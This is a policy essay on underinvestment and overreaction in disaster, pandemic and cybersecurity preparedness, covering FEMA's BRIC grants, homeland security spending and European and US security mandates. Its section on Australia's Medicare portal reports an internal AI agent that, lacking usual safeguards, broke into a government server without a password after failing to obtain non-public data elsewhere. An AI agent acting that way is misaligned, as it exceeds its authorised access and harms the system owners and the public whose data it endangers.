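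On 4 April 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending the BRIC programme, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". Aoun Angueira (2026) reports in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* that the decision halted about $3.6 billion for projects across the country and drew criticism from both parties. In May, FEMA told Congress that it had returned money set aside for BRIC to the wider relief fund.

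A group of states sued in July. FEMA then told the court that it had not ended the programme. On 5 August, Judge Richard Stearns temporarily barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and on 11 December he ruled the termination unlawful. Stearns objected to the transfer of BRIC money to post-disaster relief and to FEMA's refusal to provide a minimum amount for prevention each year, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*. But the ruling did not require FEMA to award any particular grant, and the agency could still replace BRIC with another prevention programme.

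The states returned to court in February 2026, and on 6 March Stearns set deadlines. FEMA reopened applications on 25 March, with $1 billion for two fiscal years, but it stopped paying for planning and direct technical help and gave preference to projects that were ready to build. Small towns without engineers will find those rules hard to meet, although FEMA gave extra points to poor communities.

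The court saved the programme, but only after it had lost a year. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scrambling to scale back long-planned projects. In September FEMA announced more than $160 million for disaster mitigation projects through a separate programme (*Cities, Nonprofits Can Apply For Federal Disaster Mitigation Programs*, The NonProfit Times, 2026). In late October it announced another $1.3 billion, which *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) breaks down into $400 million on offer to reduce flooding and nearly $900 million in grants for recovery and mitigation together. Because the nearly $900 million isn't split between recovery and mitigation, these figures don't show how far funding for prevention has recovered.

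BRIC fits the theory only in part. The theory predicts the transfer of prevention money into relief. But partisanship doesn't fully explain BRIC's cancellation, because Donald Trump was president both when it began and when FEMA cancelled it. FEMA said the programme had become too bureaucratic and too focused on climate change under President Biden. The programme was slow. By March 2026, FEMA had legally committed only 22% of the money for the projects it had selected. Much of the delay came from the cancellation, but even for the first round, from 2020, the figure was only 51%. Few communities yet had a finished wall that had held back a flood.

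### Making prevention visible and harder to cancel

Near-miss reports and exercises can give voters some of the evidence that successful prevention removes. A near miss is a failure that almost caused serious harm. If companies had published their Y2K faults as they found them, the public could have judged the danger before the new year, and researchers could have compared firms afterwards. For AI, hospitals could report attacks they stopped late. More reports don't always mean more danger, though, since a hospital with better monitoring will find more to report.

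Exercises can give a better idea of what would have happened without a defence. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its plants to test for the year-2000 bug, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out. A health ministry could run an AI-assisted attack on two copies of a hospital network, one with a new defence and one without. This would measure how well the defence works against that attack, but not how likely a real attack is.

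Governments can also publish estimates of the losses that their projects avoided. The states that sued over BRIC claimed that two decades of federal mitigation had saved $157.9 billion. Such figures are more persuasive from someone who doesn't run the programme or want its money. An auditor could publish the estimation method before a disaster and apply it afterwards, including to projects that failed. By contrast, after Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year-2000 bug, its official review ran to 17 pages and had no cost-benefit analysis. Quiggin recommends proper evaluation and an official sceptic, like the Catholic Church's former "devil's advocate", but doubts that either would have prevented the overspending altogether.

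Multi-year funds give some protection to projects that take longer than one term in office. BRIC's legal set-aside strengthened the states' case, but FEMA still controlled the pace of the grants. A stronger design would pay the money into a separate account and release it automatically as each project reached agreed stages.

An independent agency could go further by taking the choice of projects away from politicians who face re-election. But a legislature could still cut the agency's budget if nobody sees its successes. With secure funding, though, the agency could keep paying for defences that are no longer useful. That risk is serious for AI, where a defence can become obsolete within months, so the agency would need a secure total budget and regular outside reviews of each programme.

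## Do societies underinvest, or overreact after shocks?

Some researchers think societies chronically underinvest in protection, while others think they overreact after a frightening event. If voters reward relief and overlook preparation, governments would probably prepare too little. But in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, increases in US homeland security spending totalled more than $1 trillion, and critics argue that the money bought far too little safety.

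### What a dollar of mitigation saves

The best-known evidence for underinvestment comes from the US National Institute of Building Sciences. Its report *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019) estimates the return on several kinds of disaster protection:

| Measure | Savings per $1 spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting model building codes | $11 |
| Federal mitigation grants | $6 |
| Retrofitting private buildings | $4 |
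| Building to a higher standard than the codes | $4 |
| Protecting infrastructure | $4 |

The figure for federal grants covers about $27 billion that three agencies spent over 23 years. The institute's engineers modelled the floods, storms, earthquakes and fires that each type of project would face over a building's life, usually 75 years. They then compared losses with and without the project, counting repairs, lost business, injuries and deaths.

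Most of these savings lie far in the future, so the result depends on how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. The institute discounted future savings by about 2.2% a year. Suppose a project saves the same amount every year for 75 years and returns $6 per dollar spent at that rate. At 7%, a rate that US budget officials have also long used, it would return about $2.30, which would still make it a good investment.

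Selection is a bigger problem, because FEMA normally funds a project only if the applicant shows that its benefits will exceed its costs, so the sample leaves out most of the bad projects. The $6 is also an average, and the next project funded would probably return less. The savings come from models of future disasters, so nobody has yet observed most of them.

Healy and Malhotra used recorded damage instead of engineering models and also found that preparedness saved several times what it cost. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the United States spends too little on protection from natural disasters. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because people who use AI to cause harm can look for gaps in defenses, unlike a flood.

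### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

In 2017 a working group convened by the World Bank described the financing of pandemic preparedness as a cycle of panic and neglect. The US Congress has repeatedly approved large sums once an outbreak was under way or seemed close:

| Threat | Emergency money from Congress |
|---|---|
| Avian flu, 2005–06 | $6.1 billion |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $7.65 billion |
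| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion |
| COVID-19, first bill only, March 2020 | $8.3 billion |

Regular funding shrank in the meantime. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation. The grant for hospital preparedness fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020. The government gave out about 85 million respirator masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. In 2016 Congress took more than seven months to approve money for Zika, so officials diverted about half a billion dollars left over from Ebola.

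The pattern continued after COVID-19. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan of about $65 billion over seven to ten years. Congress never fully funded the plan, and in 2023 it took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID money.

A rough calculation suggests the plan didn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $160 billion a year. The plan would have cost at most about $9 billion a year, so it would have paid for itself if it reduced that loss by 6%.

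It is harder to say whether it would have done so. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The shrinking grants are also weaker evidence of underinvestment than they seem, because Congress set the 2002 figure just after the anthrax letters of 2001, and part of the later decline may have corrected initial funding that was too high.

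### The case against homeland security spending

Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart have made the most detailed case that a society overreacted. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they put the rise in domestic security spending over the decade after 2001 at more than $1 trillion, and complain that officials never seem to have applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to it. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* gives the simplest account of their method, which requires only four numbers: the likelihood of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, the share of the risk that the security measure removes, and the cost of the measure.

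Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the extra security, so Mueller and Stewart turn the question round and ask how many there would have to be for the spending to break even. If the extra security costs S a year, each attack would cost L, and the security removes a share r of the risk, the answer is

N = S / (rL).

They took S as $75 billion a year and assumed that the extra measures removed 45% of the risk, which they consider generous. For attacks like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, with a loss of about $100 million each, justifying the spending would take 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day (Privacy SOS, *1,667 Times Square type attacks a year necessary to justify 'security' spending*). The other rows below use the same formula with round figures for larger attacks.

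| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September | One every 14 months |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear explosion in a major city | One every 30 years |

This approach partly avoids the preparedness paradox. A decade with few attacks can't prove the security was unnecessary, but it is hard to believe that the security prevented hundreds of car bombings a year.

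The measures within that total differed widely in cost-effectiveness, however. In earlier work on aviation, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. A government that doubled its spending on the doors and dropped the marshals would have spent less and probably been safer.

### Probability neglect and the 1976 swine flu

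Mueller and Stewart blame part of the waste on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When an outcome provokes strong emotion, people react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18.

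Mueller and Stewart argue that officials make similar mistakes when they plan for the worst case and add probabilities that they should multiply. A plot that needs three steps, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but adding the figures gives 30%.

Fear can also do damage directly. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Sunstein's idea of probability neglect can explain underinvestment as well as overreaction, because people may treat a small chance as zero if the danger brings no vivid picture to mind.

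The standard medical example of overreaction is the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign. Early that year, a new swine flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Scientists feared it was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed roughly 675,000 Americans, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. They stopped in December because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, in about one person per 100,000.

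That outcome doesn't show that preparing was a mistake. If there was a 1% chance of a pandemic in which the vaccine would save 100,000 people, the programme saved 1,000 lives on average, at $135,000 each. But the government could also have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding on production and mass vaccination together, without planning a point to reconsider. Officials had worried that flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, which was a real risk of waiting. But by October the virus had had more than half a year to spread beyond Fort Dix and hadn't.

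### What an average leaves out

Critics of the overreaction argument reply that average past losses understate the risk of rare catastrophes. For example, a $5 trillion attack with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year would add $25 billion to the expected annual loss. But a 20-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no such attack, in which case an estimate based on that record would omit the entire $25 billion.

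This is a good objection to budgeting from past losses, but it doesn't justify the whole homeland security budget. The risk of a catastrophe justifies spending only on measures that make that catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Otherwise, the worst case could justify any programme at any price. Guarding nuclear material may meet this condition, but checking airline passengers' shoes does not.

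The problem is worse for AI because the probabilities are uncertain. An AI-assisted pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would add $16 billion a year to expected US losses if its annual probability were 0.1%, and $160 billion if it were 1%. The historical record isn't enough to determine which figure is more accurate. It is therefore more useful for both sides to debate particular defences, since a cheap measure that substantially cuts the risk may be worth buying at either probability.

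### Flood insurance before and after a flood

The same population can underreact and overreact in turn. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance policies in communities across the United States from 1980 to 2007. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a home that has flooded, so changes in demand mostly reflect people's beliefs about the risk.

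In the more precise data from 1990 onwards, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a large flood. It peaked the next year at 9% above its pre-flood level, then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. When another flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

One more flood should barely change the estimate of someone who knows the local history. A town with five floods in 50 years has a yearly chance of about 10%, and a sixth flood the following year raises that to 6 in 51, or 11.8%. Someone who considers only the past five years might go from 0% to 20% after a flood, and back to 0% after five years without one. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full record, and their behavior did not match that of real homeowners, who gave too much weight to recent floods. Some homeowners may forget earlier floods, and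 others may have moved in after them. Demand for flood insurance fell faster in towns with growing populations, which fits the second explanation, but towns in counties with many newcomers showed no larger jump in demand after a flood.

Television spread the reaction to people who hadn't been flooded. In communities that shared a local television market with a flooded one, flood insurance take-up rose about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so some viewers were probably responding to news that revealed little about their own risk.

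Gallagher notes that most researchers think Americans buy too little flood insurance. If so, the temporary jump brings many people closer to the right amount. But most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and some who buy after seeing a distant flood on television may not need the cover. After a flood, a riverside family can remain uninsured while a family on a hill buys a policy. The data are counts of policies by community, so they can't be used to tell how often either happens.

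A 9% rise after a flood adds nine policies in a town that had 100. If far more than nine of the previously uninsured households should have insurance, the reaction to the flood is small compared with the permanent shortfall. Contracts that last several years or renew automatically would at least keep those nine policies in force.

### Both claims can be true

Spending can be too low on average and too high just after a shock. Suppose the right budget for a defence is $10 billion a year. A government spends $4 billion a year for nine years, then $30 billion in the year after a disaster. Over the ten years it spends an average of $6.6 billion a year, about a third too little, even though it spent three times the right amount in the last year.

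Suppose also that the benefit grows with the square root of spending, scaled so that $10 billion a year is the best amount. Over the ten years, this government gains about $17.5 billion less, after costs, than it would by spending $10 billion every year. Spreading the same total evenly would recover four-fifths of that loss. A steady budget helps less with things that last, such as flood walls, and more with things that have to be maintained, such as trained staff. A temporary increase can also be right if a shock has revealed a new danger.

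Societies can spend the right amount in total but spend it on the wrong things. Much of American pandemic planning after 2005 concerned flu, but a coronavirus caused the next great pandemic. After a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, airport screeners began to check shoes. Preparing for the last event is sensible when a disaster is likely to recur in the same form, but it works less well against attackers, who can see what the defenders have fixed.

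The two positions conflict when they concern the same risk over the same period. Mueller and Stewart think homeland security spending was too high for a whole decade, and a shortage of pandemic funding wouldn't disprove that. Unlike pandemic funding, counterterrorism funding lasted after the shock. Counterterrorism gained a permanent department with about 200,000 employees and many contractors, and any politician who cut its budget risked being blamed for the next attack. Mueller and Stewart reply that the public has often accepted restrained responses, so politicians may overestimate the risk of blame.

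### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

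Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government nevertheless announced a new AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that failed to meet security obligations, refused independent checks of their models or were slow to report incidents.

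Australia did not necessarily overreact, even though its response was large and the loss was small. The incident was the first of its kind in the country, so it provided more information than another flood would in a town with 50 years of records. Suppose officials had expected one such breach every 20 years, and gave that estimate the same weight as a record of one breach in 20 years. Adding this incident would make it two in 21 years, which nearly doubles the estimated rate. The measures are also less settled than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), mandatory reporting and a new crime of failing to prevent harm are only recommended for the government's consideration, and legislation is due in 2027.

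The government responded mainly with rules for AI developers, although Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, describes the breach as exposing gaps in Australia's own defences. The package that Bot Mutiny describes includes no funding for strengthening government systems. Cyber Daily reports that the government did announce A$89.3 million in new cybersecurity funding over four years, but on 11 June, eight days before the breach. That funding comes to less than A$1 per resident per year.

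Rules for OpenAI could make a similar accident less likely and bring the next warning sooner. But they would not have repaired the portal, and a criminal could have used the same flaw without telling anyone. Services Australia could fix some of the other weaknesses at almost no cost by checking its inbox more often and agreeing in advance whom to call, but finding flaws across hundreds of government sites requires trained people and a lasting budget. In October the government had to take several sites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said Australia should use AI to find vulnerabilities before others do.

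### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his colleagues agreed that extinction was possible. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill.

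Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes proposals including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause in advanced development with a ban on superintelligence, and a special committee on AI. The House Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. None of these measures would pay for resilience. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027.

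The surge of attention therefore produced proposals quickly, but Congress provided no money for resilience in the first days. OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence the same month, amid wider scrutiny of AI safety, but the timing doesn't show that Coxon's warning prompted the commitment.

Congress had some reason to look at developers first. Coxon warned about AI that escapes human control, and offline backups or stocks of antibiotics would do little against that. Rules also cost the federal government less than grants do, and the expense falls mainly on a few companies. Those companies would normally have the stronger motive to lobby, but a post with more than 100 million views can outweigh their influence for a while.

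Preferring rules doesn't necessarily mean worse protection. Building codes, which are rules, had the highest return in the National Institute of Building Sciences study, at $11 per dollar. But building codes strengthen houses against storms. The closest equivalent for AI would be a security standard for hospitals, water companies and government portals, and neither the Australian package nor the proposals in Congress centred on one.

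## Legal duties to meet minimum security standards

A law that requires every firm to meet a security standard gives each firm more reason to expect the others to invest in security. In the earlier example of two linked firms, security costs $160,000 and neither firm wants to invest alone, but each does better by investing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. The law therefore doesn't need perfect enforcement to get both firms to invest. If security cost $250,000, enforcement would matter much more, because a firm would save $50,000 by breaking the law while the other obeyed it. If inspectors caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 to deter this.

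A mandate also stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Suppose two payroll companies each charge $10 per employee, and one spends $1 on security that customers can't see. The other can cut its price to $9 and take the first company's customers. If both have to spend the dollar, that advantage disappears, although a foreign competitor that the law doesn't cover still has it.

### Mandates, taxes and subsidies

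A government could instead tax poor security or subsidise good security. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose between a tax and a mandate when the regulator doesn't know what compliance will cost. Under a tax, firms that find security expensive buy less of it and pay the tax. Under a mandate, they all buy the required amount, whatever it costs. Suppose each extra unit of security costs c more than the last and brings b less benefit, and the regulator's uncertainty about costs has variance σ². The expected advantage of the tax is then

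σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

The mandate is better when b is larger than c, meaning that harm rises steeply as security falls short. Weakest-link defences often fit that description. If one hospital on a shared network pays the tax and stays insecure, the whole network stays exposed. Subsidies suit total-effort work, such as searching open-source code for flaws. They also suit organisations below the cyber poverty line, which can't afford to comply however large the fine. A tax also has to be based on something measurable. An inspector can check whether a firm has offline backups but can't observe its chance of a breach.

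In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Lawmakers can use the same rule to decide who should bear a security duty. If a manufacturer ships 10,000 pump controllers with the same password, the utilities that buy them might spend $100 per controller on changing it, or $1 million in total. The manufacturer could give each controller its own password for perhaps $20,000. The party that can prevent the accident most cheaply may still be unable to afford to do so, in which case someone else has to pay.

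### European and British laws

The broadest mandates are European:

| Law | Who has the duty | Maximum fine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators in 18 critical sectors | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | In force, but several countries were late to adopt it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duties began in September 2026; most others start in December 2027 |
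| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and larger IT contractors | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, as introduced | Still before Parliament in late October |

NIS2 requires organisations to take ten kinds of measure, including backups, staff training, checks on suppliers and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication (European Union, 2022). Senior managers have to approve the measures and can be liable for failures. The maximum fine is lower for "important" organisations (at least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover) than for "essential" ones (*General conditions for imposing administrative fines on essential and important entities*). Regulators also supervise important organisations only after the fact (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter VII*).

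NIS2 requires organisations to consider the social and economic impact of an incident when they decide how much security is proportionate, which in effect makes them count other people's losses. In the Gordon-Loeb example, counting those losses would raise the best level of spending from $347,000 to $532,000. Spending the higher amount would leave the firm about $54,000 a year worse off, after allowing for its own smaller losses from breaches. A 1% chance of a €10 million fine would be enough to make it comply.

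Such fines depend on national laws, which most member states were slow to pass. The deadline for passing them was October 2024, and a month later the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states (European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). In July 2026 it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court. Countries rarely pay fines in such cases because they usually pass the law before the court rules, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Dutch law, which covers about 8,000 organisations, was due to take effect on 15 August (Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*). France's National Assembly adopted its bill in November (Dalloz Actualité's *L’Assemblée adopte enfin le projet de loi cybersécurité*).

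The Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty on manufacturers, who can often prevent security failures at the lowest cost. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities and security incidents within tighter deadlines (Woollacott 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). From December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

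The UK bill would extend the 2018 rules to more of the companies that essential services rely on. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* cites a 2024 attack on a pathology supplier that led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. Regulators could designate such suppliers as critical and hold them to the same kind of standard as hospitals. In October ministers proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Most of the duties need further regulations, and ComplianceHub.wiki doesn't expect them to have much effect until about 2028.

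### US pipelines and DNA orders

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued the first of two emergency directives to the most critical operators. Operators complained that the detailed second directive suited office computers better than pumps and valves. In 2022 the TSA rewrote it to require outcomes, such as keeping the pipeline running safely when the office network is infected. Each operator now proposes how to achieve them, and the TSA approves the plan. The directives expire after a year unless the TSA renews them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

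Suppliers of synthetic DNA are the obvious party to screen orders, because they already see every sequence they make. Many screen voluntarily, but others don't, and some checks are easy to fool. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 shipped them.

A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded scientists, but not privately funded buyers, to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed legal screening duties in December 2025.

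### The EPA's water rule

US states already survey the pumps, tanks and treatment equipment of public water systems. On 3 March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to add cybersecurity to these surveys, in a memorandum that interpreted its rules as requiring states to check the security of the computers that run the equipment. Utilities would have had to repair any weaknesses the surveys found, according to JD Supra.

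Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court on 17 April. They argued that it amounted to a new rule, which the EPA had issued without the required public notice (Mitchell Williams). They also argued that Congress had limited cybersecurity requirements to large systems (Regulatory Oversight, *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems*, 2023). A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks and certify that they have done so. Two national associations of water utilities joined the case.

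The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 12 October. Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The states and associations then moved to drop their suits, so the court never issued a final ruling on their arguments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the EPA asked states to continue the checks voluntarily. Six weeks after the withdrawal, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was accessible to anyone on the internet and still had its default password. A survey might have caught these problems, which would have cost almost nothing to fix.

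Other repairs would have cost more, and the memorandum provided no new money for them. Security work priced at $50,000 costs 50 cents per household in a town with 100,000 households, but $100 per household in a village with 500. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023), the mandate would have raised water prices significantly in small and rural systems.

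Grants might have reduced opposition, but they would not have resolved the legal objections. A new law from Congress could have provided both the authority and the money. The utilities did not oppose all standards. When it announced the withdrawal, the AWWA (2023), one of the two associations, renewed its call for a collaborative approach. It has since backed an industry-led body that would write and enforce standards under EPA oversight, similar to the one for electricity.

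### Do mandates reduce incidents?

The clearest evidence that mandates reduce losses comes from building codes. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) compared insured wind damage to Florida homes built before and after the state adopted a stricter code. They found that the code cut losses by as much as 72% and each dollar of extra building cost saved about $6. As with floods, though, the result applies only loosely to losses caused by attackers.

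Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018) studied US hospitals that certified they met federal standards for electronic records, which include a security review. They compared breaches at these hospitals and at similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Certified hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental leaks by staff rose at first and later fell, and certification was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders. Hospitals received federal money for certifying, so the study measures the combined effect of the standard and the subsidy. In an earlier study of healthcare, Kwon and Johnson found that security investments worked better when organisations made them voluntarily than when regulation required them.

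The British government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic controls, make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure probably overstates the certificate's effect, because organisations that choose to get one are likely to be more careful in other ways too.

Official reviews found that Britain's 2018 rules were raising security standards, though unevenly across sectors. The reviews do not show how many attacks the rules prevented. The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled to 204 in the year to September 2025, but this doesn't prove that the rules failed, since attackers had also improved.

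Even a small effect could justify the new UK bill. The government expects it to cost less than £150 million a year and estimates that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, so the bill would pay for itself if it cut those losses by about 1%. Because it covers only part of the economy, it would have to prevent a larger share of the losses from attacks on the organisations it covers. If those attacks caused a tenth of all losses, it would have to prevent about 10% of that tenth.

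### Where mandates go wrong

An organisation can satisfy an auditor and still be insecure. The retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before attackers broke into its cash registers. Card companies impose that standard by contract, but a legal duty can fail in the same way if inspectors mainly check documents. An insecure organisation is less likely to pass a test in which testers attack its real system, but such tests cost more.

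Detailed rules also go out of date. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every 90 days. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that someone who knew an old password could guess the new one within five attempts for 17% of accounts. The US standards agency advised against routine changes in 2017, but some rules still required them for years. AI makes rules go out of date even faster. A two-week deadline for installing patches made sense when attackers took months to exploit a flaw, but it no longer does. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that DNA screening software missed many of them. Suppliers were able to improve the software quickly because no law specified the screening method.

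Outcome-based duties, such as those in NIS2 and the revised pipeline directive, last longer. But a small organisation may not know what is "appropriate", and an inspector may struggle to prove a violation. Companies that operate in several countries also face duplicate work. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs dealing with overlapping British and European rules.

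Lawmakers often exempt small firms from minimum security standards. NIS2 leaves out most companies with fewer than 50 employees, and the UK bill would cover only medium and large IT contractors. These exemptions spare small firms some heavy costs, but they leave a gap wherever one poorly secured firm can expose others. The British power to designate critical suppliers could close part of that gap.

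Passing a law doesn't guarantee compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eight Countries Face EU Action Over NIS2 Deadline Failings* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had identified six critical sectors with particularly acute difficulties. It is too early to judge whether NIS2 fines deter violations. Legiscope's *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026) warned in September against unqualified lists of "first fines" because public evidence on enforcement is limited.

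### The voluntary American approach

In 2026 the US government responded to AI-driven cyber threats mainly with voluntary cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Subramanian and Eastland (2026), in *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, report that an earlier draft set a 90-day timeline and the final order created no licensing system. The order also called for a clearinghouse, later named Golden Eagle, where companies and agencies could exchange information about software flaws.

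In July the White House set up a group to coordinate this work between AI developers and providers of essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name the participants. Members are supposed to share the flaws they find and avoid duplicate searches.

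This should work well where everyone gains from cooperating. Finding a flaw once and sharing the fix is a best-shot good, and the developers probably have the best tools for the search. Voluntary rules are also quicker to change than laws. But the order does not require a hospital to install the fix, nor does it pay for someone to do so. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said at a conference in August that government and business had historically been reactive about network security and might not have time to recover from AI-driven attacks (Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026)).

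Voluntary schemes also tend to attract organisations that already take security seriously. Britain launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge in July with more than 60 signatories, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone (Muncaster, 2026, *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*). A small water company with no security staff is much less likely to sign. The UK bill would place duties on essential services whether or not they volunteer.

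### Should software suppliers be liable?

Buyers can rarely tell a secure program from an insecure one, and most software licences limit what a supplier has to pay if something goes wrong. Suppose fixing a flaw before release would cost $2 million and save 10,000 customers $1,000 each in expected losses, or $10 million in total. A supplier that bears none of those losses has little financial reason to fix the flaw, but one that had to pay for more than a fifth of them would fix it. Liability also covers flaws that no regulator has listed.

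But sometimes the customer can prevent a breach more cheaply than the supplier. The attackers who stole Equifax's records used a flaw in free software, and the volunteers who maintained it had published a patch about two months earlier. By then, the cheapest way to prevent the theft was for Equifax to install the patch. If suppliers had to compensate every victim in full, customers would have less reason to install patches, which is the problem Varian found with strict liability in weakest-link systems. Suppliers also can't remove every flaw from a large program, and heavy damages could drive out small firms and discourage volunteers from sharing code.

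A negligence rule avoids some of these problems, because a supplier pays only if it took too little care. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed this kind of liability, with legal protection for suppliers that follow a recognised standard for secure development. Congress did not pass it during Biden's term. The legal protection would make costs more predictable, but suppliers might do only what the standard requires, even after it goes out of date.

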